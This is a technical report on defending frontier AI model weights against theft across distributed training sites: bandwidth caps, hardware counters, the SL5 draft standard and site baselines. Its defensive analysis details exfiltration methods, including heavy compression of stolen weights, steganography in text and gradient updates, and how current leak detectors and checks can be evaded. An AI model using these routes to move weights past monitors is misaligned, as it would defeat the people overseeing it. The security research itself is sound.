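Assuming engineers can solve this, compression makes a large difference in the example of 100 million users. Ten pages of plain text take 240,000 bits. Converting the words to tokens more than halves that, and compressing the tokens losslessly to 9 percent of their size leaves about 10,000 bits. The daily total falls from 24 terabits to about 1, so a cap set at that level would delay the theft of a trillion-weight model by 16 days instead of 16 hours. If rewriting the text more briefly halved the remaining traffic, the delay would be about a month.

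### How attackers shrink the weights

Thieves can use compression too. Developers already store weights in fewer bits to run models more cheaply, but they need the compressed model to work well immediately. Brown and colleagues pointed out that a thief doesn't, so a thief can compress the weights much more heavily, then spend time and computing power repairing the damage after getting them out.

Their method divides each layer's weights into small groups. A clustering program finds a limited set of typical groups, called a codebook, and replaces each real group with the number of the closest entry. It repeats this on the remaining errors, up to four times. After the theft, the attacker rebuilds approximate weights from the codebooks and trains the model a little more on ordinary text, and on example conversations if the original was a chatbot.

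The team tested this on two open models from Alibaba, with 1.5 and 7 billion weights. The scores below are percentages on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge where guessing scores about 25%. The last column shows how long a thief would need to copy out a trillion-weight model, compressed to the same degree, under the 30-day cap.

| Model | Bits kept per weight | Score (original score) | Time to leave |
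|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | 2.03 | 55.5 (56.5) | 3.8 days |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 1.15 | 54.9 (56.5) | 2.2 days |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.58 | 48.4 (56.5) | 1.1 days |
| Qwen2-7B | 3.01 | 65.5 (70.5) | 5.6 days |
| Qwen2-7B | 2.26 | 61.2 (70.5) | 4.2 days |
| Qwen2-7B | 1.5 | 48.5 (70.5) | 2.8 days |

Brown and colleagues summarize their results as compression of 16 to 100 times "with minimal trade-offs". A 16-fold reduction would cut the 30 days to under two. The 16-fold figure comes from the smaller model, which lost only 1.6 points at 1.15 bits per weight, although going from 16 bits to 1.15 is a reduction of about 14 times. Repairing the model took a billion tokens of training, about 0.01% of what Alibaba had used to train it. When an established method compressed the model to the same size, it scored no better than guessing.

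The larger model did much worse, losing 22 points at a reduction of only 11 times. It had received only 50 million tokens of repair training, so a thief who trained it for longer could probably recover more of the loss. The upper figure of 100 times has weaker support. It comes from compressing Llama-3-70B, a model with 70 billion weights, to 0.1 bits per weight. The weights appeared to change little, but the team never ran the compressed model to see whether it still worked.

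There are two more reasons to be careful with these ratios. They start from 16 bits per weight, but companies often run models at 8 or even 4 bits. If a developer based its cap on a 4-bit copy, going down to 1.15 bits would speed up the theft by only about 3.5 times. The thief also has to do the clustering on the victim's computers, where someone might notice the extra work. Brown and colleagues suggest that the thief could reduce this risk by processing a few weights at a time.

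The thief's compression of the weights almost cancels out the developer's compression of the text. In the example with 100 million users, lossless compression of the text lengthened the theft from 16 hours to 16 days. Compressing the weights by a factor of 14 shortens it to a little over a day. A developer that wants to keep its 30 days needs another way to slow the theft.

### Making the thief hide

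Checking what leaves the building could be that advantage. If the developer inspects outgoing traffic, the thief can't simply send a large file and has to hide the weights inside answers that look normal, for example through subtle choices of words. This is called steganography, and it wastes most of the available bandwidth. Brown and colleagues estimated how many days it would take as

T = (M × c) ÷ (E × N × s)

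where M is the size of the model in bits, c is the fraction left after compression, E is the number of bits each user receives per day, N is the number of accounts the thief controls, and s is the share of each answer that can carry hidden data.

In one example, a thief tries to steal a model with 1.8 trillion weights, using up to 200,000 fake accounts and hiding data in up to a tenth of each answer. At those limits, with ten pages of text per account a day, the theft would take 6,000 days, or 188 days if the weights were compressed by a factor of 32. If the developer has a 0.1 percent chance of catching the thief each day, compression raises the thief's chance of success from about 0.2 percent to 83 percent. If the daily chance of detection is 2 percent, the thief's chance of success is only about 2 percent even with compression, so a theft this long is likely to succeed only if the developer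 is bad at detecting it.

Stolen weights are much easier to hide in images and speech than in text. If each user also receives one image a day, stealing the compressed weights takes under four days, and half an hour of speech a day cuts that to about four and a half hours. Brown and colleagues therefore suggest generating images and speech on separate machines, so that the servers with the main model send out only text.

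The team also tried to protect the weights themselves. Extra training made a model only 3 to 10 percent harder to compress. Another defense regularly rearranges the weights without changing what the model does, so that pieces stolen at different times don't fit together. The team found that a thief could undo this for a single layer, though reassembling a whole model seemed much harder. The most practical measure was a hidden mark that records when and where a copy was made. Adding it takes a tenth of a second, and it remained after some further training, but the team didn't test it against someone trying to remove it. The mark can't prevent theft, but a developer with several sites could use it to identify which one had lost the weights.

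### Enforcing the cap in hardware

A cap is only as reliable as the device that enforces it. A program on a server can measure or limit the server's traffic, but an intruder who controls the server may be able to switch the program off or falsify its reports.

A monitor can also be too slow to catch a theft. Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026), in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, built a software monitor for two connected servers to help companies prove to outsiders that they were not training new models. A monitor against theft would work in a similar way. Their monitor took a reading every 15 seconds, and the link between the servers, at 100 gigabits per second, could carry 187 gigabytes in that time. A trillion-weight model compressed to 1.15 bits per weight takes up 144 gigabytes, so it could be copied out before the monitor registered anything.

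A slow cable avoids both problems. A connection running at the original Ethernet speed of 10 megabits per second would need more than 18 days to carry 16 terabits, whatever software the thief controlled. Greenblatt recommends outgoing cables that physically can't carry much data, in case every other control fails. Incoming data, such as software and customers' questions, could use separate one-way cables.

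He also recommends counting the outgoing bits in several independent ways. An optical splitter can divert some of the light in a fiber to a second counter, which could come from a different manufacturer in case the first has a hidden flaw. The counters need no internet connection, since a guard can read the total from a screen. They also work without reading the content of the traffic, so encrypting the stolen weights wouldn't help a thief get past them. This is the main reason to trust such a device more than ordinary security software, which has to distinguish good traffic from bad and can misclassify it.

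Splitters are harder to use on the very fast links inside a cluster. nacicankaya's *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* lists open questions about them, including whether the divided light would need amplifying. These questions should matter less on a slow outgoing link.

A network processor is more flexible. AMD's *Pensando Salina DPU* describes one that can sit between a server and the network, drawing power from the server but needing no software on it. Sarbakysh and Moskvin mention a prototype from the company Amodo that uses such processors to limit the bandwidth of individual trays of chips. However, administrators manage AMD's device over the network, so an intruder who got into the management system might be able to raise the limit, whereas a slow cable has no setting to change.

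That inflexibility also limits legitimate use. When Sarbakysh and Moskvin generated one picture every two seconds, traffic peaked at around 700 kilobytes (5.6 megabits) per second, which would use up nearly all of the 30-day cap. The cap also applies to the developer's own transfers, so sending a finished trillion-weight model to another data center over the capped connection would take 30 days, the same as for a thief. Greenblatt suggests physically moving the weights under guard instead.

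### What a cap does not stop

An intruder who can't steal a model's weights may still be able to use the model where it is. The contractors who reached Anthropic's Mythos Preview did this, and The Next Web reports that the model was running without the filters that normally block dangerous biological requests. A bandwidth cap would not have stopped them, because they only needed the model's answers, which the connection is meant to carry. Greenblatt considers this kind of misuse much less bad than losing the weights, but still potentially very harmful.

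Distillation gets around a cap in the same way. According to rud.is, Anthropic counts a distillation attack as successful if it collects at least roughly 10,000 transcripts and they noticeably improve the attacker's model. Even at 10,000 tokens each, that many transcripts would pass through a 6.2-megabit-per-second connection in less than five minutes. Anthropic has been making distillation harder by other means, and it expects this to make stealing the weights more attractive by comparison.

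Data can also leave by routes other than the network cable. An intruder might send signals through the timing of ordinary messages, though Greenblatt expects engineers could keep such leaks very small. He would shield the building with metal to block radio signals. The simplest route is to carry the weights out on a portable drive. To prevent this, Greenblatt would give the data center a single entrance, let no equipment out once training had begun, and have staff work in groups of five who watch one another. Guards would search and scan everyone leaving, although a metal detector might miss a storage device with no metal in it. A developer with several sites would need to do all of this at each one that holds the weights.

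## Why training links defeat the cap, and the proposed answers

A cap of 6.2 megabits per second can keep a trillion-weight model in a building for 30 days because the model is large and the answers to customers are small. But training sites exchange updates that are often as large as the model. A link that can deliver those updates in time can carry the weights out just as fast.

### How long a theft takes

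Suppose that in each exchange a site sends g bits for every weight, and the link has to deliver them within S seconds. If the model has N weights, the link needs a capacity of N × g ÷ S bits per second. A thief who wants the weights at w bits each has to move N × w bits. If the thief can use a share f of the link, the theft takes

T = S × (w ÷ g) ÷ f

seconds. N cancels out, so the result is the same for a model of any size. At a site that only answers customers, a larger model is harder to steal, because the answers don't grow with the model. Between training sites the traffic does grow with the model, so its size no longer protects it.

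S depends on whether the chips wait for each exchange. If they keep computing, S can be as long as the synchronization interval, the time between one exchange and the next. If they have to wait, the developer will want S to be much shorter.

In Epoch AI's hypothetical training run across 23 sites, the chips wait for each gradient exchange, so the link has to deliver a 16-bit gradient in about 0.19 seconds. A 16-bit copy of the weights is the same size, so it takes the same time to send. The link would be idle for most of each five-second step, and a thief could send about 25 copies between exchanges without delaying the training.

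Slower links also carry the weights out quickly. The 12-billion-weight model that Google DeepMind trained with Decoupled DiLoCo takes up 192 gigabits at 16 bits per weight. At the 2 to 5 gigabits per second that Douillard reports, copying it would take 38 to 96 seconds.

A developer could go further and have its sites exchange updates for a trillion-weight model only once an hour, at 4 bits per weight. Spread over the hour, this traffic needs 1.1 gigabits per second, about 180 times the 30-day cap. At that rate, a thief could steal a 16-bit copy of the model in four hours, or a 4-bit copy in one.

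| Link | 16-bit copy, using the whole link | 4-bit copy, using the whole link | 16-bit copy, using 1% of the link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's hypothetical run | 0.19 seconds | 0.05 seconds | 19 seconds |
| Decoupled DiLoCo, 12 billion weights | 38 to 96 seconds | 10 to 24 seconds | 1.1 to 2.7 hours |
| Hourly 4-bit updates | 4 hours | 1 hour | 17 days |

A thief who took over the whole link would interrupt the training, and someone would notice. But on the two faster links, the theft would probably be over before anyone could respond. The need to stay hidden slows the thief down enough to matter only with hourly updates.

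In an experiment by Sarbakysh and Moskvin, training sent about a gigabyte per second between two servers, while answering requests sent about 10 kilobytes. They also trained a model with 8 billion weights using DiLoCo, with an exchange every 500 steps. This cut the total traffic from over 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes, still enough for six 16-bit copies of the model.

Some researchers want to use this difference to stop training. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests capping the bandwidth around groups of, say, 128 chips, so that text can get through but gradients can't. A government could then check that a rival was not secretly training a large model. Sarbakysh and Moskvin found that a limit of one megabyte (8 megabits) per second would make training impractically slow. That limit is slightly higher than the 30-day cap, so a cap that protects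 a trillion-weight model is about as tight as one meant to prevent training.

### One cap around all the sites

The simplest answer is to treat the sites as a single protected area that includes the links between them. A thief in Wisconsin who sends the weights to Atlanta gains nothing if Atlanta already has a copy. The thief still has to get the weights out of one of the sites, and each site can have a tight cap on its connection to the outside world. Similarly, chips inside one building exchange far more data than any cap would allow, which is harmless as long as the data stays in the building.

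This answer lets the developer train at full speed, but it works only if every site enforces its outward cap. Even then, if five sites each allow 6.2 megabits per second, a thief who controls all five can send a different fifth of the weights from each and finish in six days. To keep the 30-day delay, the developer would have to lower each site's cap to about 1.2 megabits per second. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) describes an extreme version of such a theft, in which 10,000 servers each leak one ten-thousandth of a model.

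Having more sites can help when the developer also serves customers. In the earlier example of 100 million users, the compressed answers came to about a terabit a day, and a cap at that level delayed the theft of a trillion-weight model by 16 days. If ten sites shared those customers equally, each could have a cap one-tenth as high, and a thief at one site would need 160 days, though a thief at all ten would still need only 16. Spreading out the customers helps against a bribed technician at one site, but much less against an intruder with a password that works everywhere.

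The equipment at both ends of each link also has to be trustworthy. The fiber between Wisconsin and Atlanta crosses hundreds of miles of land that the developer doesn't guard, so the developer has to encrypt everything sent over it. Someone who taps the fiber can then record the traffic but can't read it without the key.

A cap does almost nothing to protect an encryption key. A typical key is 256 bits long and would pass through a 6.2-megabit-per-second connection in less than a ten-thousandth of a second. An intruder inside one site could send the weights to the other over the training link while an accomplice records the encrypted signal from the fiber. If the intruder also gets the key out, the accomplice can decrypt the recording. The developer therefore has to make sure that nobody can extract the key from the encryption device.

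*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for the highest level of protection, addresses this danger on the long links it allows. It requires at least two encryption devices from different suppliers in a row at each connection, so that a flaw in one doesn't expose the traffic. Both must meet a US government standard for hardware that protects keys. This makes the accomplice's job much harder, but it doesn't help if an intruder can copy data before it reaches the first device and send it out by another route.

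A shared perimeter with well-protected links is probably good enough against most attackers, but it doesn't solve the weakest-site problem, because a thief can still pick the site with the least reliable cap.

### Exchanging less data

The developer could also try to shrink the training traffic to fit under the cap. By the same formula, if a theft using the whole link must take 30 days, the sites can exchange updates only once every 30 × g ÷ w days.

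| Bits sent per weight | If the thief needs 16 bits per weight | If 4 bits are enough | If 1.15 bits are enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 (an ordinary gradient) | 30 days | 120 days | 417 days |
| 4 (a rounded update) | 7.5 days | 30 days | 104 days |
| 0.22 (only the largest changes) | 10 hours | 39 hours | 5.7 days |

The last column uses the heaviest compression that did little damage in the earlier experiments on stolen weights. That compression worked well only on a small model, so the middle column is a more reasonable basis for planning. With ordinary gradients, the sites would hardly ever communicate during a 100-day training run.

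The figure of 0.22 bits comes from a real training run. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes how at least 70 participants, up to 20 at a time, trained a 72-billion-weight model over the internet. Each participant sent only the 64 largest changes from every block of 4,096, using 2 bits for the size of each change and 12 for its position. That averages 14 bits for every 64 weights, or about 0.22 bits per weight. Each participant stored what it had left out and added it to the next round's changes, so small changes could build up until they were large enough to send.

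The finished model did about as well as Meta's much older LLaMA 2 70B on several tests, after training on roughly half as much text. Each round had 20 minutes of training and about 70 seconds of communication. If the traffic had been spread evenly over the round, a link just fast enough for one participant's updates would have taken 26 hours to send out a 16-bit copy of the weights. A link fast enough to send an update in 70 seconds would have taken about 85 minutes.

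To get from 26 hours to 30 days, the rounds would have to be about 28 times longer, with almost 900 training steps between exchanges, up from 30 in the actual run. At one step every five seconds, a ten-hour interval would contain about 7,000 steps. Lidin and colleagues write that even exchanging every 100 steps, as an earlier project did, makes the model worse. Sarbakysh and Moskvin used 500 steps, but they measured traffic, not model quality.

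Another option is to limit the total data that crosses the link during the whole run. If the total is smaller than the model, no thief can send a complete copy, however patient they are. The method behind Covenant-72B came close to this in a small experiment. Sarfi, Thérien and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining*, trained a 512-million-weight model on eight groups of chips and compared the methods by their loss, a measure of prediction error.

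| Method | Data per exchange | Exchanges | Total sent | Loss (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary data parallelism | 1.02 GB | 2,445 | 2,494 GB | 2.69 |
| DiLoCo | 512 MB | 163 | 84 GB | 2.76 |
| Largest 3.12% of changes | 17.2 MB | 163 | 2.8 GB | 2.70 |
| Largest 0.78% of changes | 5.45 MB | 163 | 0.9 GB | 2.79 |

The version that sent the least data sent 0.9 gigabytes in total. That is less than a 16-bit copy of this model, which takes up 1.02 gigabytes, but enough for three 4-bit copies. Sending 3.12 percent of the changes produced a model almost as good as ordinary training did, but required sending nearly as much data as three 16-bit copies contain.

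The run was also very short, and longer runs need more exchanges. Covenant-72B trained on 1.1 trillion tokens, or about 5,500 rounds at its average number of participants. A participant in every round would have sent as much data as 75 copies of the model at 16 bits. So a limit on the total data sent doesn't look workable for a large model, unless someone finds a way to train with far fewer exchanges.

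Reinforcement learning needs less traffic between sites, but still too much for a cap to protect the weights. For a model with 7 billion weights, Miahi and Belilovsky reduced each update from 14 gigabytes to 140 megabytes. They estimated that keeping the chips busy 90 percent of the time, with 50 seconds of work between updates, would require a link of about 0.2 gigabits per second. At that speed, a thief could copy out the whole model in under ten minutes.

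The developer could at least keep the fast traffic one-way. A site that only generates attempts at tasks sends back nothing except text, so the new weights could reach it over a one-way cable and the developer could cap the outgoing text separately.

For a big site, however, even the text may need too much bandwidth for a cap to protect the weights. Sarbakysh and Moskvin put the output of DeepSeek's R1 model at up to about 10,000 tokens per second per chip. At that rate, and at two bytes per token, 100,000 chips would produce 16 gigabits of text per second. A connection that fast could carry out a trillion-weight model in 17 minutes. Compressing the text to 9 percent of its size would allow a slower connection, which would take about three hours to carry out the same model.

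### Checking what the links carry

If a link has to be fast, the developer can try to make sure it carries only training updates. A device at the end of the link can easily block traffic to unapproved addresses and raise an alarm if an exchange is larger than expected or comes at the wrong time. A thief then has to hide the weights inside the updates instead of sending them as extra traffic.

Updates have plenty of room for hidden data. The last few bits of a 16-bit gradient are mostly noise, so a thief could probably replace one bit in each number without harming the training. The thief could then send out a 16-bit copy of the weights in 16 exchanges. In Epoch AI's hypothetical run, with an exchange every five seconds, that would take 80 seconds. If the thief replaced only one bit in every hundred numbers, it would take a little over two hours.

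Developers have a good way to look for data hidden in ordinary text. Rinberg and colleagues run the model again with the same random numbers and check whether it would have chosen the same words. Because the answer is already written, the check can process all the words at once, which is typically 3 to 10 times as efficient as writing them. In a test on a model with 30 billion weights, the method cut a thief's capacity to hide data to less than 0.5 percent of the original, making a theft over 200 times slower.

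*Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (2026) tested a detector that can check for leaks after every answer without accumulating false alarms. It failed to catch some attacks within 250 answers when they leaked only a few hundredths of a bit per token. That rate is probably slow enough to protect the weights, but the paper concludes that small secrets could still get out. An encryption key for a training link would be one such secret.

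Training updates are harder to check, because recomputing a gradient takes about as much work as computing it the first time. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) proposes recomputing some of the work on a protected processor. That processor is much slower than an AI chip, so it checks only a few steps, chosen at random and in secret. If it checked 1 percent of exchanges, a thief who needed only 16 exchanges would have an 85 percent chance of avoiding every check, while one who needed 1,600 would almost certainly face at least one.

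But a check might not expose the thief. *OVIG* (2026), which describes a similar way to check training done by an outside company, notes that honest runs on different hardware produce slightly different numbers. So the checker has to ignore small differences, and a thief could hide data in them.

Some tests need less computation because they don't repeat the calculation. *SENTINEL* (2026) compares each worker's results with a running average to find any that look unusual. In Covenant-72B, a validator tested whether a participant's update made the model better at predicting a small sample of text. These tests are meant to catch people who sabotage the training or fake their share of the work. A thief wants the training to go well, and a genuine update with data hidden in its noise would probably pass both. *OPFL* (2026) warns that without further checks, someone who sees only an update can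 hardly tell even a made-up one from a real one.

The developer could leave less room for hidden data instead of searching for it. Rounding updates to 4 bits removes most of the noise in which a thief could hide it. The format also has to be strict. Covenant-72B's updates list 64 changes from each block, and their order doesn't affect the result, so a thief could use the order to encode about 296 bits per block. At that rate, the thief could send out a 16-bit copy of the model in a little over three days without changing what any update does. A simple device could prevent this by sorting every list before sending it.

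Inspection would work best for reinforcement learning that sends exact lists of changed weights, as in *SparseRL-Sync*. A second computer at the training site could compare the old and new versions of the model, make its own list of the changes, and block any message that differs from that list by even one bit. It would not have to redo the training or allow for small errors. A thief would then have to hide data in the model's actual weights, which would be much harder without damaging the model.

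Even a legitimate update may be worth stealing, however, because many updates contain real weights. On the schedule in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, the entire model crosses the link every 24 steps if the syncer, which merges the sites' work, is at a different site. Inspecting the traffic could not detect a thief who only recorded it.

Updates in reinforcement learning reveal less of the model. Miahi and Belilovsky cite earlier work in which reinforcement learning changed only 5 to 30 percent of a model's weights overall, so a recording of every update would miss most of the model. But a thief who also had a forgotten checkpoint from just before the reinforcement learning could apply the recorded updates to it and get the finished model.

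### Carrying updates on drives

A developer could also do without fast links and have couriers carry the updates on encrypted drives. Moving 2 terabytes a day is equivalent to about 185 megabits per second, or 30 times the cap. Two terabytes is enough for a 16-bit copy of a trillion-weight model, so every day the couriers would move as much data as a thief needs to steal one.

Drives have the advantage that a thief can't use them from a distance. A hacker who controls every computer at a site can write the weights onto a drive, but someone still has to take the drive somewhere the hacker can read it. Guards can count the drives, seal them, and send two people with each one. The developer also has to send the keys separately and check drives arriving from other sites for malicious software.

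The drawback is that sites can exchange updates only once or twice a day, because Wisconsin and Atlanta are about 12 hours apart by road. That is far too slow for synchronous training. Epoch AI's run needs about 1.8 million exchanges, which would take nearly 5,000 years at one a day. With low-communication training, each site would have to work alone for about 17,000 five-second steps between daily exchanges.

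Reinforcement learning might tolerate such long intervals better, because each site can generate attempts and learn from them on its own. Miahi and Belilovsky showed that this can work when the sites regularly merge their results, but in their 7-billion-weight example the sites merged every eight steps. At 50 seconds per step, sites that merged once a day would run about 1,700 steps between merges. It is unclear whether their models could still be merged successfully after that many steps.

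### The single-facility rule

Thiergart and colleagues propose using drives instead of links for large transfers between sites. Version 0.1 of their standard, a preliminary draft from March 2026, requires developers to keep the weights of the most dangerous models in Weight Enclaves, isolated networks that must each stay inside one facility. A developer may have several enclaves but may not connect them directly. Hardware limits how much data can leave each enclave, and anything over the limit has to travel on encrypted physical media. The draft doesn't yet specify the limit.

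Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that training across distant sites "may prove infeasible" under this rule. They mention reinforcement learning with a daily exchange of drives as a speculative option. The wording also seems to allow very small updates, which could pass through the limited connection and then cross the wider network around the enclaves. At 6.2 megabits per second, that connection could carry about 67 gigabytes a day, enough for two updates to a trillion-weight model if they were compressed as heavily as Covenant-72B's. Sending both would leave the enclave little capacity for anything else.

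The rule depends on whether anyone can secure a long-distance link against a major government, even with several encryption devices in a row, which Thiergart and colleagues list as an open question. If so, a future version could allow fast links between enclaves, and the developer could put one cap around all of them. If not, they say the rule would severely restrict or rule out training across distant sites, and they ask for ideas on how to train with drives instead.

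The caution is understandable because the standard is meant to stop operations with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, up to a billion dollars and years to prepare. A criminal gang would have far more trouble recording traffic from a long-distance cable and stealing the keys from two different devices, so a developer that only wants to stop such gangs has much less reason to give up its links.

It is also unclear how much a developer could fit into one facility. The draft requires special protection for cables that carry an enclave's traffic outside its secure area, even if the traffic is encrypted, and it mentions connections between buildings. This suggests that an enclave might be able to cover several buildings on one campus. If so, a developer could still train on a campus like Meta's in New Albany. If a facility means a single building, the rule would affect the largest campuses as well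 as networks like Microsoft's.

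## What a uniform security baseline would require

A uniform baseline is a minimum set of security requirements that every site must meet before it may hold the weights. Thieves can choose which site to attack, so the baseline should require every site to withstand the same attackers. Sites can do this with different equipment. If one site has older chips that can't hide data from the people who run them, the developer could compensate by letting fewer people near those machines.

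RAND's security levels are a convenient way to set the target, since each one describes a type of attacker. To meet a level, a site has to resist that attacker by every route. A site that could keep out a government's hackers but not a bribed technician wouldn't reach SL3, which covers insiders.

Five equally protected sites carry more total risk than one, so a developer needs a stricter baseline for them than for a single campus.

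### The SL5 Standard

The draft SL5 Standard is probably the most direct attempt so far to write such a baseline. The SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit project founded in March 2025, wrote it. Two months after the founding, Thiergart said the group had around 40 people. When the draft came out in March 2026, the technical side alone had 100, including security engineers from leading AI developers, government specialists and data center operators. The task force wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to switch to it within six months of deciding to. Senior security staff at OpenAI and Anthropic contributed, though Thiergart and colleagues note that contributors don't necessarily endorse the whole document.

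The draft builds on NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, a large catalog of controls. It is an overlay, a document that lists only what an organization has to add or change. The version that Thiergart and colleagues updated in June 2026 has 43 controls. These cover measures that take years to prepare, such as changes to buildings and chips, so a site that met all 43 would still need many ordinary protections.

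The rule for multiple sites is that "all facilities must comply with all SL5 requirements", including offices. An engineer in San Francisco whose computer can reach protected information has to work in the same kind of secure room as a technician at the data center. If the baseline covered only data centers, an attacker could easily get in through the engineer's office.

A developer worried mainly about criminals could do without many of these controls, which are meant to stop the most capable governments. It could still adopt the rule that a site either meets the whole baseline or stays disconnected.

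### Buildings and staff

Thiergart and colleagues base their building requirements on the rules for SCIFs, the rooms in which US intelligence agencies handle their most sensitive information. Walls, floor and ceiling have to form a closed shell, with shielding that keeps radio signals inside. The shell can't have windows unless a safety code requires them. People enter through a small chamber with two interlocking doors, so nobody can slip in behind a colleague. Wireless devices, cameras and microphones have to stay outside. Guards have 5 or 15 minutes to respond to an alarm, depending on how the material inside is stored.

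The racks of machines that process the weights also need their own shielding, which must weaken escaping signals by 100 decibels, or a factor of ten billion.

The draft sorts staff into five tiers. Everyone fills in a form modeled on the US government's questionnaire for security clearances, and the top two tiers also require interviews with the employee and their references. The developer repeats the checks every 18 months for the lowest tier and every 13 months for the highest. Only people in the highest tier may enter a secure area without an escort, and nobody may be there alone.

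The highest tier could include many people, although Thiergart and colleagues describe it as being for custodians of the weights, which suggests a small group. If each site needs 20 pairs of people at work around the clock to replace broken parts and escort visitors, and each round-the-clock post takes about five people, that comes to 200 people per site, or 1,000 at five sites. The developer would have to recheck about 77 of them every month. With fewer pairs, broken machines would wait longer for repairs.

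The same vetting may not be possible everywhere. Thiergart and colleagues note that laws in California and Illinois may restrict employee monitoring, and they haven't settled how to screen people who aren't US citizens. A developer may have to make up for weaker checks at one site with stricter escort rules. It is also unclear whether a private company can vet people well enough without the government's help.

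Two-person approval is easier to make uniform because software can enforce it. The draft requires it for operations on the weights, and at least one of the two approvers must be in the highest tier. Each can hold part of a cryptographic key, so neither can act alone. A site with few senior staff could get its second approval from another site.

### Links between sites

The draft requires two encryption devices in a row, from different makers, which would take a lot of equipment on a fast training link. If each device handled 100 gigabits per second, a link with the full 400 terabits per second of Microsoft's network would need 4,000 channels. With two devices at each end of every channel, there would be 16,000 devices to inspect and keep up to date.

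Low-communication training would need far fewer encryption devices. With five-second steps, Decoupled DiLoCo would use about 70 gigabits per second for a model with two trillion weights, which fits on one channel with four devices. The link could still carry the weights out quickly, but the developer could protect it much more carefully. Encryption devices are safest if they block all traffic when they fail, so with a single channel, one failure would interrupt the exchange. Thiergart and colleagues haven't yet decided how to arrange spares.

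The rule on cables is much harder to meet. Any Weight Enclave traffic leaving the secure area must travel through hardened conduit with alarms, even if encrypted. The usual rules for SCIFs require this only for unencrypted traffic.

Such conduit seems practical between neighboring buildings, but not along the 700 miles between Wisconsin and Atlanta. Suppose the developer wanted a guard to reach any point on the route within five minutes of an alarm. At 60 miles per hour, a guard could cover five miles in each direction, so the route would need 70 posts and about 350 guards, compared with 250 in the earlier example of five entire sites.

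It isn't clear that the rule is meant to cover the long-distance link between sites. Enclaves at different sites may not connect directly, so data would leave an enclave over its capped connection, enter the wider secure network and then cross that link. If the data still counts as enclave traffic on the link, the whole route needs conduit. Otherwise the encryption devices are enough. The second reading makes more sense, because Thiergart and colleagues explicitly allow the secure network to include distant offices and data centers.

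### Copies, software and disconnecting a site

NIST tells organizations to record which machines hold sensitive information, who has access to those machines, and when the information moves. In the earlier example, five training sites created more than 200 full copies of the weights a day, so software would have to keep this record. A single record should cover every site, including the clusters that test checkpoints. The developer can then search each site's storage for copies that aren't in the record, which somebody either forgot or made without permission.

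The SL5 draft requires stricter control of software than most workplaces do. Inside a Weight Enclave, the chips may run only programs that the developer has tested and cryptographically signed. Engineers can't write and run code interactively there, but they can in the wider secure network, where AI models may also run experiments inside confined environments.

If all sites accept the same signed programs, the developer can fix a flaw once and send the correction everywhere. A site that installs the correction two weeks late is the weakest site for those two weeks. Guo and Tomlinson report that the average time between the disclosure of a flaw and the first attack using it has fallen sharply since 2018. But whoever controls the signing key can run a program at every site, so signing should require two people.

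The baseline should also specify who can disconnect a site and how quickly. If the bandwidth cap on outgoing traffic works, staff have days to investigate an intruder. If the cap has failed, or someone is taking data from a training link, staff may have only seconds, so an automated system has to cut the connection.

Disconnecting a site over a false alarm is expensive. Suppose each of five sites has $10 billion worth of chips that last five years. Leaving all the chips idle costs about $1.1 million an hour. In synchronous training, disconnecting one site stops the others too, at least until the developer reorganizes the run. With Decoupled DiLoCo, the other sites keep training, so an hour's interruption costs about $230,000. An engineer on a night shift may hesitate to spend that much on a suspicion, unless the developer has made clear in advance that a reasonable mistake won't be punished.

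The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* recommends writing response plans specifically for incidents such as the theft of weights. For a network of sites, such a plan would have to include changing every key and password the affected site shared with the others. The developer can practice its response by disconnecting each site in turn. NIST's catalog includes deliberate disruption as a way to test how systems cope.

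### What other rules require

NIST's catalog already requires an organization that stores data or runs systems at an alternate site, in case the main one fails, to give both sites equivalent controls. NIST adds that a system spread over several places may count as an alternate site if it serves this purpose. A site that keeps checkpoints so that training can survive the loss of another site seems to qualify. A site that only adds computing power might not, even though a thief could steal the same weights there.

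The catalog also recommends placing the two sites far enough apart that one disaster doesn't hit both, but notes that distance matters less for hostile attacks. Two sites 700 miles apart may therefore be no safer from theft than two sites on the same road.

The European Union has a broader requirement. *Code of Practice* (Zacherl, 2025) reproduces the code that companies can follow to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Companies that sign it promise "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for their most capable models and the physical infrastructure. The promise covers a model's whole life, including training, until the company publishes the weights or securely deletes them. That deletion should include old checkpoints. A model is exempt if it is less capable than one whose weights anyone can download.

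The code lets each company define adequate security. According to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025), the appropriate measures depend on the company's stated "Security Goal", though they include protecting unreleased weights and guarding against insiders. If that goal is to stop criminal gangs, a training site that can't stop them would seem to break the company's commitment, wherever the site is. But a company could choose an easier goal that its weakest site already meets.

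According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), companies may show in other ways that they comply with the Act. The European Commission has been able to enforce the rules since August 2026, for example by requesting information or access to a model, or by ordering a recall. It could therefore ask a company how it protects each training site.

The United States came close to requiring a similar baseline for some data centers abroad. In January 2025, the government issued a rule that tied their approval to security conditions, but it later rescinded the rule. The rule would have done little for a domestic network such as Microsoft's, which connects sites in Wisconsin and Atlanta.

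Guo and Tomlinson wrote in July 2026 that AI data centers still lack established security standards of their own. Their draft is a step toward such standards but covers only the computing systems, leaving buildings, staff and outer perimeters to a separate project. The European standards body ETSI has published requirements for the platforms that run AI, as reported in Help Net Security's *ETSI sets security requirements for AI data centers and cloud platforms*.

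NIST's guidance is voluntary for private companies, but it may become mandatory in practice. *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley Rein, predicts that parts of the new draft could end up in government purchasing rules and commercial contracts, as earlier NIST publications have.

### Checking that sites stay equal

Under the SL5 draft, a company's chief security officer or a site's own security manager certifies that the site meets the standard. Thiergart and colleagues question whether this provides meaningful assurance compared with government approval. When a company uses several sites, their managers may also interpret the same requirement differently. A single team could inspect every site, and it shouldn't report to the people who run them.

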